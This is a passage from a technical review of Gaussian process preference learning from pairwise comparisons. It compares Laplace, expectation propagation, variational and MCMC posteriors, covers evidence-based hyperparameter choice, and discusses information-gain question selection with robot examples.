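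A growing bound does not prove that the error grows, but the error can fail to shrink in an extreme case. Suppose every question compares two new items and all the items are far apart in feature space. The prior makes their rewards independent, so an answer about one pair gives no information about any other. Each pair therefore has the same posterior as if it were the only pair compared. With s = 0.1τ, the approximation gives each winner a 72% chance of winning again, while the exact chance is 95.5%, and both figures are the same after 1,000 questions as after one.

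Most applications lie between these two cases, because the kernel shares information between similar items. If people compare hundreds of handover speeds between 0 and 1 metre per second, there are hundreds of rewards to infer, but with ℓ = 0.25 a handful of values describes nearly all of the variation in the reward curve. Each new speed then adds very little uncertainty, and the posterior can narrow much as it would for a few items. With many features or a short length scale, new items are mostly far from old ones, and the situation is closer to the extreme case. Accuracy therefore depends on how many comparisons bear on each reward difference and whether their results limit it from both sides, so the total number of comparisons is a poor guide by itself.

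## Setting the length scale and the noise level

The calculations so far have taken the length scale ℓ and the comparison noise s as known. In practice, users normally choose them by maximising the *evidence*, which is the probability of the observed comparisons with the reward integrated out:

p(comparisons | ℓ, s) = ∫ p(comparisons | **f**, s) p(**f** | ℓ) d**f**.

This is the constant Z of the exact posterior, now treated as a function of the settings.

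### Fit against flexibility

The evidence is the probability of the observed answers, averaged over reward functions drawn from the prior. We could estimate it by sampling many such functions and averaging the probability each one gives to the answers. For a fixed list of m questions, the evidences of all 2ᵐ possible sets of answers add up to one, so settings that make some sets more probable must make others less probable.

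Suppose a robot hands over a cup at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second, and a person who never makes mistakes compares the middle speed with each of the other two. The table gives the probability of each outcome under two length scales.

| Outcome | ℓ close to 0 | ℓ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The slower speed wins both times | 17% | 41% |
| The faster speed wins both times | 17% | 41% |
| The middle speed wins both times | 33% | 9% |
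| The middle speed loses both times | 33% | 9% |

Under either length scale, some reward function fits each outcome perfectly, so we compare the length scales by their evidence instead of their best fit. If the slower speed wins both times, the evidence favours the long length scale, because most smooth curves keep rising or keep falling over this range. If the middle speed wins both times, the evidence favours the short one.

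Noise spreads the probability more evenly. With a very noisy judge, each of the four outcomes has a probability of 25%. A model that treats each of m answers as a coin flip has evidence 2⁻ᵐ, which is a useful baseline for a fitted model.

### The Laplace version

The evidence is an integral over all the rewards, and the Laplace approximation makes it easy to compute. In terms of the function S from the search for the mode, it is

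(2π)^(−n/2) |K|^(−1/2) ∫ exp(−S(**f**)) d**f**,

where n is the number of items. Replacing S with its second-order expansion around the MAP estimate turns the integrand into exp(−S(**f**_MAP)) times an unnormalised Gaussian with covariance (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹. That Gaussian integrates to (2π)^(n/2) |K⁻¹ + Λ|^(−1/2). The powers of 2π cancel and the two determinants combine, which leaves the formula that Chu and Ghahramani use:

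evidence ≈ exp(−S(**f**_MAP)) · |I + KΛ|^(−1/2).

The first factor is the probability of the answers at the MAP estimate, multiplied by a penalty exp(−½ **f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**) for rewards that are improbable under the prior. The second is the ratio of the approximate posterior's volume to the prior's. It is small when the rewards must be tuned precisely to explain the answers, so it penalises flexibility.

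The table shows these parts for the earlier example, in which item 1 beats its neighbours, items 0 and 2, with v = ℓ = 1.

| | s = 1 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answers at the MAP estimate | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Penalty for improbable rewards | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Remaining fraction of the prior's volume | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Laplace evidence (product of the three) | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Exact evidence | 0.24 | 0.23 |

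At s = 0.1 the Laplace evidence is much too low. Most of the error comes from the volume term, because the curvature at the mode makes the posterior look narrower than it is.

Chu and Ghahramani find the best settings by deriving the gradient of the log evidence and using it to maximize the log evidence. Trying every combination on a grid is practical only for a few settings. With ten values per setting, one length scale and one noise level require 100 fits, but six length scales and a noise level require ten million. The gradient search is over the logarithms of κ and σ, which keeps both positive. The gradient must account for the change in Λ when new settings move the MAP estimate.

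### Only the ratio of reward scale to noise

The evidence has the same scale ambiguity. If we multiply the rewards and s by a constant c, K grows by a factor of c² and Λ shrinks by the same factor, so KΛ stays the same. The value of S at the MAP estimate doesn't change either. Fitting both v and s would therefore give a line of equally good settings.

Users therefore fix either v at 1, as Chu and Ghahramani do, or σ² at 1/2 (so that s = 1), as Benavoli and colleagues do. A fit with v = 1 and σ = 0.05 in the first convention is the same model as v = 200 in the second. Fitted noise levels or prior variances from papers that use different conventions are comparable only after this conversion.

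### What one comparison does to the Laplace evidence

A derivation for a single comparison shows how the Laplace evidence can be misleading. Before the result is known, either item is equally likely to win, so the exact evidence is 1/2 for all settings and the comparison provides no information about ℓ or s.

The Laplace evidence does depend on them. As before, let τ be the prior standard deviation of the reward difference, z the MAP estimate of that difference divided by s, and r = φ(z)/Φ(z). The determinant is 1 + z(z + r), and the penalty for improbable rewards is exp(−zr/2), so

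Laplace evidence = Φ(z)·exp(−zr/2)/√(1 + z(z + r)).

For τ = 1, the Laplace evidence is 0.50 at s = 1, 0.37 at s = 0.1 and 0.26 at s = 0.01. Maximising it would therefore raise the noise level, although the data contain no information about the noise. It would also raise the length scale, because a longer ℓ makes the two rewards more alike and so reduces τ. With s = 0.1 and two items at distance 1, the Laplace evidence rises from 0.38 at ℓ = 1 to 0.50 at ℓ = 10. Both changes make the answer closer to a coin flip under the model.

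The same calculation for repeated comparisons of one pair shows that informative data can outweigh this bias. Each entry below is the probability of one particular sequence of answers.

| Results | s = τ, exact | s = τ, Laplace | s = 0.1τ, exact | s = 0.1τ, Laplace | s = 0.01τ, exact | s = 0.01τ, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win | 50% | 50% | 50% | 37% | 50% | 26% |
| 10 wins | 9.1% | 8.9% | 44% | 29% | 49% | 23% |
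| 7 wins, 3 losses | 0.076% | 0.075% | 0.0093% | 0.0092% | 0.00093% | 0.00093% |

When the comparisons have mixed results, the Laplace evidence is almost equal to the exact evidence at every noise level, and both clearly favour high noise. After ten straight wins, both are higher at s = 0.1τ than at s = τ. As the noise decreases towards zero, the exact evidence keeps rising towards 50%, while the Laplace evidence peaks near s = 0.15τ and then falls.

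The bias can also accumulate across comparisons. Suppose 50 comparisons involve 100 different items, all far apart in feature space. The evidence is then a product of 50 one-comparison terms. Its exact value is 2⁻⁵⁰ at every noise level, but the Laplace evidence is about 1.8 million times higher at s = τ than at s = 0.1τ. A program that relied on the Laplace evidence would report a confident estimate of high noise from data that contain no information about the noise level.

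Most datasets lie between this case and repeated comparisons of one pair, since their items are related and some appear more than once. These calculations do not determine how large the bias is for such datasets. The bias should matter most when new items keep arriving and the answers rarely conflict.

### The exact evidence and a bound

The exact evidence is Z, the probability that all m perceived differences are positive. Z is an m-dimensional integral, and a search over settings has to recompute it at every step.

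Benavoli and colleagues therefore split the comparisons at random into b blocks of 30 and compute the probability Pᵢ of each block separately, with a fast numerical routine. They then use the inequality

evidence ≥ P₁ + … + P_b − (b − 1).

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one block differs from what was observed is at most the sum of the blocks' individual chances of differing. They choose the kernel's parameters by maximising the right-hand side with simulated annealing, a randomised search.

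This bound is useless as an estimate of the evidence when there is more than one block. Any single comparison has a prior probability of 1/2, so no block can have a probability above 1/2, and the bound is at most 1 − b/2 for b blocks. That is zero for two blocks and −1 for four, whereas the evidence is always positive. The bound can still be used to rank settings, because maximising it is equivalent to maximising the sum of the block probabilities.

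However, a sum of block probabilities ranks settings differently from the evidence. If one block has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and another 10⁻⁸, doubling the first adds about ten times as much to the sum as multiplying the second by a thousand. The block with the highest probability can therefore dominate the choice of settings. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities would avoid this, but would no longer give a bound of this kind.

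### Exact posteriors with Laplace settings

An analysis that samples from the exact posterior can still depend on the Laplace approximation through its choice of hyperparameters. Takeno and colleagues sample from the exact posterior in several of their methods, but they always choose the kernel's length scales with the Laplace evidence, refitting them every ten rounds in their optimisation experiments. A bias towards long length scales could therefore affect their results, but a bias towards high noise cannot, because they fix the noise variance σ² at 10⁻⁴.

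Takeno and colleagues justify their choice of noise level partly by citing Kuss and Rasmussen for the claim that the Laplace evidence is accurate when the noise variance is below 1. Kuss and Rasmussen found the reverse, that Laplace's method agrees closely with EP when the *prior* variance is small relative to the noise. If the kernel variance is 1, the setting of Takeno and colleagues corresponds to s = 0.01τ for distant items, where Laplace's method gives an evidence of 0.26 for one comparison instead of the exact 0.50.

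Their other justification is a plot of the Laplace evidence against the length scales for Branin, a standard two-dimensional test function, alongside the EP version and a numerical estimate of the exact integral. They judged both approximations reasonable, and Laplace was fast. The plot covers only one function, but it is better support than the citation because it shows how the error varies with length scale, and an error that is the same at every length scale does not affect which one is chosen.

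Benavoli and colleagues also give both posteriors the settings that maximise the Laplace evidence in their one-dimensional comparison. In their larger benchmarks, they choose settings for the Laplace method by maximising the Laplace evidence and for the exact method by maximising the block bound, so any difference in performance could come from the settings as well as the posterior.

### The risk of a single estimate

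Maximizing even the exact evidence can give unreasonable settings when there are few comparisons. In the three-item example, where the middle item beats both neighbours, the exact evidence approaches its maximum of 1/3 as ℓ and s both shrink to zero. The fitted model would then share no information between items and treat the person's answers as free of error, based on only two comparisons. The Laplace evidence is also highest as ℓ shrinks to zero, but with s at about 0.9.

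The ten straight wins cause a similar problem. The exact evidence is highest at zero noise, where the model gives the loser no chance of winning an eleventh comparison. Chu and Ghahramani note that a full Bayesian treatment would average over the settings instead of picking the best ones. If we consider only the three noise levels in the table and give them equal prior probability, their posterior weights are proportional to the exact evidence, which gives 9% for s = τ, 43% for s = 0.1τ and 48% for s = 0.01τ. The averaged probability that the loser wins next time is then about 0.9%, and most of it comes from s = τ, which has the smallest weight.

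With continuous settings, the average requires simulation. Chu and Ghahramani warned in 2005 that this might be too slow to use in practice. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* now does it for tuning a self-driving car's trajectory planner, with five parameters to adjust. Its MCMC sampler draws the rewards and the settings together, from

p(**f**, settings | comparisons) ∝ p(comparisons | **f**, settings) × p(**f** | settings) × p(settings).

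For each sample of the rewards and settings, the program computes the Gaussian distribution of a new item's reward given that sample and draws a value from it. The collected values reflect uncertainty about the settings as well as the reward, and no step uses the Laplace approximation.

The last factor, p(settings), is a prior that the user has to supply, and with few comparisons it can determine the result. Two models in the controller paper combine a passenger's comparisons with numerical scores from a simulation. The first learns from the data how strongly the two sources are related, using a prior that favours a strong relation. The second assumes that the passenger's reward equals the simulated score plus a correction. In five trials with a simulated passenger, the second model gave better and more consistent results. The researchers suspect that the first was more sensitive to how well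 its settings could be inferred, because the relation between the sources is hard to identify from limited data. Averaging over the settings did not remove this difficulty, since both models did so.

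## Other approximations and how accurate they are

The Laplace approximation describes the posterior by its peak and the curvature there. Expectation propagation (EP) instead matches means and variances, variational inference minimises an overall measure of mismatch with the posterior, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the exact posterior. How much more accurate these methods are than the Laplace approximation depends mainly on how noisy the judgements are.

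### Expectation propagation

EP replaces each probit factor with a Gaussian factor, so that the product with the prior is Gaussian. In effect Laplace's method does this too, since it amounts to GP regression on invented measurements, but the two methods invent different measurements. Kuss and Rasmussen describe EP for yes-or-no labels. With comparisons, each factor depends on a reward difference d, and one update has three steps:

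1. Remove one comparison's Gaussian factor from the current approximation. The rest gives d a Gaussian distribution with some mean μ and variance τ².
2. Multiply this distribution by the exact factor Φ(d/s) and compute the mean and variance of the result.
3. Choose a new Gaussian factor that produces the same mean and variance.

Step 2 has a simple formula. With t = μ/√(τ² + s²) and r = φ(t)/Φ(t),

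mean = μ + τ²r/√(τ² + s²),

variance = τ² − τ⁴r(r + t)/(τ² + s²).

The program cycles through the comparisons until the factors stop changing. Kuss and Rasmussen could not prove that this always happens for classification, but they never saw it fail.

With a single comparison, step 1 leaves only the prior, so EP gives the exact posterior mean and variance. For τ = 1 and s = 0.1, EP treats a win as a noisy measurement of the winner's lead, with a value of 1.26 and a noise standard deviation of 0.77. Laplace's method instead uses a value of 0.28 and a noise standard deviation of 0.42.

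With several comparisons the match is only approximate, because step 1 uses Gaussian approximations of all the other factors. If the same item wins ten comparisons in a row at this noise level, the exact posterior for its lead has mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.58, while EP gives 0.94 and 0.40. EP's mean is about right, but its standard deviation is too small because it treats ten overlapping pieces of evidence as more informative than they are. Its estimate of the probability of another win is still accurate, at 98.9% compared with the exact 99.6%, whereas Laplace's method gives 83%.

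In classification, EP and Laplace's method both take time that grows as the cube of the number of labels. With comparisons, their running times can differ more, because each EP update changes the whole n × n covariance matrix, where n is the number of items. One pass of EP over m comparisons takes about m·n² operations, compared with n³ for a Newton step in Laplace's method. For 10,000 comparisons among 100 items, a pass of EP takes about 100 times as many operations as a Newton step.

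### Variational inference

Variational inference searches for the Gaussian q that is closest to the posterior p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over draws from q. The program cannot compute this divergence directly, because it does not know the constant Z in the posterior. It instead maximises

Σₖ E_q[ln Φ(dₖ/s)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where dₖ is the winner's reward minus the loser's in comparison k. This expression equals the log evidence minus the divergence, so maximising it over q minimises the divergence. It is also a lower bound on the log evidence. Each expectation is an integral over one reward difference, which a computer can evaluate numerically.

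The divergence heavily penalises a Gaussian that puts probability where the posterior has almost none. After a win at low noise, the fitted Gaussian therefore puts little probability on negative differences, even if that makes it too narrow. The table shows the result for one comparison with τ = 1 and s = 0.1.

| | Exact | Laplace | EP | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (mean or mode) | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
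| Standard deviation | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Winner really worse | 3.2% | 27% | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| Winner better by more than 1 | 32% | 2.4% | 37% | 33% |
| Winner wins again | 95.5% | 72% | 90% | 97% |
| Evidence, or bound on it | 50% | 37% | 50% | 41% |

The variational Gaussian is too narrow but gives better win probabilities than EP, partly because its narrowness happens to offset its lack of skew. It is inaccurate in the tail, giving a lead of more than 2 a probability of 0.3% when the exact figure is 4.6%. As the noise vanishes, its mean tends to τ and its standard deviation slowly tends to zero, so it concentrates on a single size for the gap even though the data show only the gap's sign.

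The bound has the same weakness as the Laplace evidence. One comparison carries no information about the noise, yet the bound falls from about 50% at s = 1 to 41% at s = 0.1, so maximising it would favour higher noise. In a related result on two classification datasets, Kuss and Rasmussen found that the bound, evaluated at EP's Gaussian, resembled the Laplace evidence more than it resembled EP's own estimate. The settings that maximised the bound also predicted less well than those that maximised EP's estimate.

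Variational inference is attractive mainly because it scales to large datasets. It can describe the posterior through the rewards at a limited number of *inducing points*, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of items instead of its cube. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, use at most 200 inducing points. They take candidates from the compared items and from 100 points spread evenly over the feature space. If there are more than 200 candidates, they keep those that reduce the variance most.

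Wu and Gardner also derive an exact formula for how a further comparison would change the mean reward of any item x. If the current posterior is Gaussian and x₁ beats x₂, the mean rises by

r·Cov(f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₂))/√(τ² + s²),

with τ² now the current variance of f(x₁) − f(x₂). This is EP's mean update extended to other items. The formula is exact for one step, but it starts from an approximate posterior, and Wu and Gardner note that refitting the model after the answer would almost always give a slightly different mean. Their experiments compare rules for choosing questions, with the same variational model throughout, so they do not show how accurate that model is.

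### Sampling the exact posterior

MCMC avoids choosing a Gaussian at all. In the recipe for sampling the exact posterior, the hard step is to draw the perceived differences **u**, which must all be positive. The samplers differ only in how they do this. Benavoli uses linear elliptical slice sampling, which moves from one allowed point to the next as follows:

1. Draw a new point from the unrestricted Gaussian.
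2. Trace the ellipse, centred on the origin, that passes through the current point and the new one.
3. Calculate which parts of the ellipse satisfy all the constraints.
4. Pick a random position on those parts as the next sample.

The new point in step 1 may violate the constraints, but step 4 never does, so the sampler discards nothing.

Takeno and colleagues prefer Gibbs sampling, which updates one perceived difference at a time while holding the others fixed. Given the others, uⱼ follows a one-dimensional Gaussian restricted to positive values. Before the restriction, its mean and variance are

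uⱼ − [Γ⁻¹**u**]ⱼ/[Γ⁻¹]ⱼⱼ and 1/[Γ⁻¹]ⱼⱼ,

so the program has to invert Γ only once. (The pseudo-code that Takeno and colleagues print omits the leading "uⱼ −" and adapts the rest to their opposite sign convention, which leaves the mean wrong.)

They timed both samplers on models fitted to three standard test functions, with ten trials each.

| Test function | Features | Slice sampling | Gibbs sampling |
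|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 4 | 1.61 s | 0.54 s |
| Holder table | 2 | 1.71 s | 0.55 s |
| Hartmann6 | 6 | 1.64 s | 0.56 s |

Successive Gibbs samples were also less correlated, so each one added more information. Some of the difference in running time may come from the code, since Benavoli and colleagues used their own implementation of the slice sampler.

The result may not hold for every dataset. Takeno and colleagues suggest that Gibbs sampling did well because there were only as many constraints as dimensions, and they expect slice sampling to do better when constraints greatly outnumber dimensions. That happens in Benavoli's noise-free model. It samples the rewards directly, so 40 comparisons among 16 room temperatures give 40 constraints in 16 dimensions.

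Repeated questions also slow Gibbs sampling. If someone compares the same pair twice at s = 0.1τ, the two perceived differences have a correlation of 0.99, so each update can move one only slightly while the other is fixed. If we ignore the restriction to positive values, the sampler needs about 100 rounds of updates for each effectively independent draw. The random comparisons in the timing test rarely repeat a pair.

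Takeno and colleagues also reduce the number of samples needed. To estimate an item's mean reward, they average its conditional mean given **u** rather than sampled rewards, which removes the noise of the last sampling step. They prove that this never increases the variance of the estimate. For one comparison with τ = s = 1, it lowers the variance per draw from 0.68 to 0.18, so about a quarter as many draws give the same accuracy. At s = 0.1 there is almost no gain, because **u** then nearly determines the reward difference.

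Sampling requires computation that Laplace's method avoids. The matrix Γ has one row per comparison, so 1,000 comparisons among 20 items require a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, while Laplace's method works with a 20 × 20 one. Sampling also averages over many draws to make each prediction, while Laplace's method uses a single formula. An active learner that scores thousands of candidate questions has to repeat this averaging for each one while the person waits.

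### Conditioning on one sample

A method that Takeno and colleagues call *hallucination* keeps part of the benefit of sampling with much less computation. The program draws one **u** from its exact distribution and treats it as if the person had reported those differences. Ordinary GP regression on these differences gives a Gaussian posterior.

With one comparison, τ = 1 and s = 0.1, this Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.61 for the exact posterior. Its centre varies randomly between draws, falling below 0.13 in a tenth of them and above 1.64 in another tenth. A single hallucination is therefore a poor and overconfident approximation of the posterior, but averaging over many of them recovers the exact posterior, including its skewness.

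Using a random draw of **u** matters because conditioning on the mean or mode would give the same narrow Gaussian every time and lose the skewness. Computing the mean or mode also takes a lot of computation. In an earlier workshop paper, *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Hallucination Believer*, Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama point out that one draw is fast enough even though it requires MCMC. In the later paper, they describe the time for a single posterior sample as comparable to EP.

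The method is meant for choosing questions. It takes a new draw each round, so the program can act on a different plausible reward each time. In the workshop paper it performed about as well as methods that average over many samples, which led Takeno and colleagues to suggest that hallucination may matter more than accurate prediction. They leave the reason open. Estimating a win probability from a single fit still requires many draws.

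### Classification tests

Kuss and Rasmussen ran the most thorough comparison of Laplace's method, EP and MCMC, though with class labels instead of pairwise preferences. They used two datasets, one of radar signals (Ionosphere) and one of handwritten 3s and 5s. On each, they varied the length scale and the prior variance over a grid, and measured the evidence and the quality of predictions on held-out cases.

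EP agreed very well with MCMC on both measures, while Laplace's method gave lower evidence and less informative predictions. For the digits, the highest contour on the log evidence plots is −92 for EP and MCMC but −100 for Laplace's method, a factor of about 3,000 in probability. For the radar data, the corresponding figures are −65 and −70.

They then compared Laplace's method with EP on six datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation. They chose each method's settings by maximising that method's estimate of the evidence. The information score is the average number of bits the predicted probabilities provide about the true label, beyond random guessing. For two equally common classes, the maximum is one bit.

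| Data | Cases | Errors, Laplace | Errors, EP | Information, Laplace | Information, EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 351 | 8.84% | 7.99% | 0.591 | 0.661 |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 3.21% | 3.21% | 0.804 | 0.805 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 22.77% | 22.63% | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| Crabs | 200 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.682 | 0.908 |
| Sonar | 208 | 15.36% | 13.85% | 0.439 | 0.537 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,540 | 2.27% | 2.21% | 0.849 | 0.902 |

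The crab data show the typical failure most clearly. Both methods misclassified 2% of the crabs by sex, but Laplace's probabilities were much too close to 50% and so carried a quarter less information. For breast cancer and diabetes, the choice of method made almost no difference. In those two datasets EP's latent values were only about 1.4 and 1.6 times as large overall as Laplace's, whereas in the sonar data they were nearly 600 times as large. The methods seem to agree when fitting the data does not require a strong signal. Because each method was also used to choose its own settings, the table does not separate errors in the posterior from errors in the evidence.

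Kuss and Rasmussen recommended EP when MCMC is too slow, and they advised against Laplace's method, especially when the probabilities matter. In their programs, Laplace's method and EP both took a few minutes for several hundred cases, while a single sampling estimate of the evidence could take several hours. These timings are from 2005, and estimating the evidence is harder than sampling the posterior, so they are a poor guide to how long MCMC predictions take today.

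### Tests on comparisons

Takeno and colleagues made the same comparison for preference learning. They drew a random one-dimensional function from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, simulated 50 comparisons between randomly chosen points, and fitted each method with the same kernel. The noise variance σ² was 10⁻⁴. They used a long Gibbs run, with 10,000 retained samples, as the ground truth.

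Laplace's method was inaccurate, while EP reproduced the mean and the 95% intervals of individual rewards very well. However, for pairs the person had already compared, EP overestimated the probability that the loser was really the better item.

They then fitted 50 random comparisons on each of the Ackley, Holder table and Hartmann6 functions, with ten trials per function. They checked predictions at the compared items and at 100 random points. Laplace's method underestimated every quantity they measured. EP was again very accurate for individual rewards, but it misjudged the probability that one item was better than another when that probability was close to 0 or 1. It also ranked some pairs incorrectly by this probability, so a program that uses these probabilities to choose its next question could choose a different question than it would with the exact model.

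EP's mixed accuracy is consistent with the shape of the posterior, in which reward differences are usually more skewed than individual rewards. EP's Gaussian is therefore much better for plotting individual rewards than for making predictions about pairs. Kuss and Rasmussen could not have seen this problem, because each of their labels depended on one latent value, and those values had nearly Gaussian distributions.

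These tests are demanding because they assume an extremely consistent judge. If the kernel variance is 1, σ² = 10⁻⁴ means that someone who compares two distant items twice gives the same answer 99.5% of the time. With more noise, the methods agree more closely. For one comparison with s = τ, the exact chance that the winner wins again is 66.7%, while EP gives 66.8% and Laplace's method gives 65.3%.

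### Is any Gaussian good enough?

Benavoli and colleagues argue that no symmetric approximation is adequate for preference learning. Takeno and colleagues agree that the skewness matters, but they object to a one-sided test of EP in which every item in one interval lost and every item in another won. EP was more accurate in their own tests with random comparisons, but it still made errors on pairs.

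The two groups therefore disagree less than the criticism suggests. EP does better on individual rewards than the one-sided examples imply, but random comparisons confirm that a Gaussian can give poor win probabilities when judgements are very reliable. Neither set of tests includes a judge who often gives different answers to the same question, so the results do not support a general rule against Gaussian approximations.

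A skewed approximation might be a compromise between speed and accuracy. *Laplace and skew-Laplace approximations for Dirichlet process mixture posterior density* (2026) tests one for a different task, estimating an unknown probability density. Correcting for skewness typically reduced the distance from an MCMC benchmark by 15–40%, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The plain Laplace approximation was still the fastest method. Preference posteriors have a different shape, so the gain may differ in size.

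Many researchers still choose the Laplace approximation. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* needs the slope and curvature of the reward as well as its value, and a Gaussian posterior gives the joint distribution of all three. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* relies on a Gaussian posterior for its simple win-probability formula. *DT-PBO* lists EP and MCMC as alternatives but leaves testing them to future research. Of these recent applications, only *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* uses MCMC.

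Laplace's method is fast and simple, which makes it a good choice when judgements are noisy or when only the order of the items matters. The case for it is weaker when the judge is consistent and a program relies on the probabilities of the judge's answers. EP is then clearly better for individual rewards, but accurate win probabilities require sampling.

| Method | What it matches | What it gets right | Main error at low noise | Cost |
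|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Peak and curvature | Usually the order of two items | Rewards too close together, win probabilities too near 50% | Lowest: one optimisation |
| EP | Mean and variance, one factor at a time | Means and intervals of individual rewards | Probabilities for pairs | Similar to Laplace in classification, higher with many comparisons per item |
| Variational inference | Smallest divergence from the posterior | Mean and win probability in the one-comparison example | Spread too narrow, evidence too low | Moderate, and scales well with inducing points |
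| MCMC | Exact posterior, given enough draws | All predictions, including skewness | Random error from a limited number of draws | Highest: many draws, averaged for every prediction |
| Hallucination | Exact posterior, on average over draws | Variety when choosing questions | Any single draw is overconfident | One draw, then ordinary GP regression |

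## Choosing questions and acting on the learned reward

A learned reward can help predict a person's next choice, decide what to ask, or pick an item to use. The approximate win probability, Φ(μ/√(s² + τ²)), is above one half exactly when the mean difference μ is positive, so the sign of μ is enough to identify the more likely winner. The spread τ doesn't affect that prediction, but other tasks depend on more of the posterior.

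| Task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Predict a winner or rank items | Sign of each difference in mean reward |
| Weigh reward against cost | Size of the difference |
| Choose an informative question | Win probability and spread of the difference |
| Explore items that might be the best | Upper tail |
| Avoid items that might be bad | Lower tail |

When judgements are very reliable, the Laplace approximation still usually gets the order right, but it can be far off on everything else in the table.

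### Predicting the winner

Chu and Ghahramani tested how well their method predicts which of two items wins a comparison. They used five datasets in which every item has a known numerical value, such as a house price, and the item with the higher value wins. They trained on randomly chosen pairs, tested on 20,000 others, and repeated this 20 times. As a baseline, they trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the same pairs.

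| Data | Features | Training pairs | Errors, support vector machine | Errors, GP with one length scale | Errors, GP with one length scale per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 27 | 100 | 16.01% | 14.43% | 16.56% |
| Triazines | 60 | 300 | 20.37% | 17.78% | 18.26% |
| MachineCpu | 6 | 500 | 15.31% | 12.12% | 12.86% |
| Boston housing | 13 | 700 | 13.30% | 12.85% | 10.44% |
| Abalone | 10 | 1,000 | 18.76% | 17.29% | 17.35% |

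The GP with one length scale made fewer errors than the support vector machine on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on three (Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone). Separate length scales clearly helped only on Boston housing. On Pyrimidines the error rate rose by two points, perhaps because 100 comparisons are too few to fit 27 length scales.

Chu and Ghahramani also used the method to learn which of two labels suits an item better, with a separate GP for each label. On five classification datasets, the GPs again made fewer errors on pairs of labels than the support vector machine, and the difference was significant on two. In a simulation where an agent ranked between two and ten actions, the GPs' advantage was largest when there were many actions.

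The judge in the first set of tests never made a mistake, because the known values decided every comparison. The approximate win probabilities can be least accurate for this kind of judge, but an error rate doesn't measure this, because predictions of 51% and 99% count the same if the favoured item wins. The results are good evidence that the method orders items well, but they don't show whether its probabilities are accurate.

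### How much an answer can teach

An active learner tries to ask the questions whose answers will teach it the most. Chu and Ghahramani suggested this in 2005 as future work, and Bıyık and colleagues derived a score for it. The score uses the entropy of a yes-or-no answer,

h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain.

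The *information gain* of a question is the average amount by which its answer would reduce the uncertainty about f. This is hard to compute directly because f is a whole function. But information gain is symmetric, so it also equals the amount by which knowing f would reduce the uncertainty about the answer. If the difference d between the two rewards has mean μ and standard deviation τ, then

gain = h(Φ(μ/√(s² + τ²))) − E[h(Φ(d/s))].

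The first term is the current uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the rewards exactly, which comes from noise in the person's answers. A good question therefore has an answer that the model cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

The second term is an average over d with no simple formula. Bıyık and colleagues use the approximation

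h(Φ(z)) ≈ exp(−z²/(π ln 2)),

which has the correct value and curvature at z = 0 and stays close elsewhere. The right-hand side has the shape of a Gaussian density, and the average of such a curve over a Gaussian d is

E[h(Φ(d/s))] ≈ c/√(c² + τ²) · exp(−μ²/(2(c² + τ²))), where c² = (π ln 2/2)·s² ≈ 1.09s².

The table gives the score for four questions with s = 1.

| Mean difference, μ | Standard deviation, τ | Win probability | Information gain |
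|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.04 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.28 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 92% | 0.12 bits |

A comparison of an item with itself has μ = 0 and τ = 0, as in the top row. The answer is completely unpredictable, so the first term is 1. Knowing the reward would not make it more predictable, so the second term is also 1. The gain is therefore zero, the lowest possible score, because information gain is never negative. A rule that scored questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would give this useless question the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues point out that some earlier methods for choosing robot questions could compare a trajectory with itself.

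The second term of their printed formula should contain 2σ², as their noise model implies, instead of σ². With the printed formula, comparing an item with itself still scores zero, but other questions score too high. For example, if we already know that the gap between two rewards is exactly s, the answer gives no new information, yet the formula gives 0.23 bits.

#### When the approximation repeats itself

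The score depends on the win probability and the spread, so errors in the posterior can change which question looks best. Suppose item a has beaten item b once, with τ = 1 and s = 0.1 before that comparison. The program can now repeat that question or ask about a new pair whose expected rewards are equal and whose reward difference has a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Question | Gain under the exact posterior | Gain under the Laplace approximation |
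|---|---|---|
| Same pair again | 0.16 bits | 0.63 bits |
| New pair | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |

The new pair is clearly the better question under the exact posterior. Repeating the old question looks better under the Laplace approximation, because it gives the winner a 72% chance of winning again instead of the exact 95.5%. With s = 1, repeating the question yields 0.20 bits under both posteriors, so this problem also disappears when judgements are noisy.

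### Teaching a robot to play golf

Bıyık and colleagues tested their score on ten people who taught a robot arm a form of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were, and it learned a reward from the speed and angle of its shots. Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order. Three methods chose 15 questions each, and the other five were random test questions.

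| Reward model | How it chose questions | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | Information gain | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear | Information gain | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| GP | At random | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The GP with chosen questions did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. However, the accuracy figures come from only 50 answers, five from each of ten people, so the difference is between 37 and 31 correct predictions.

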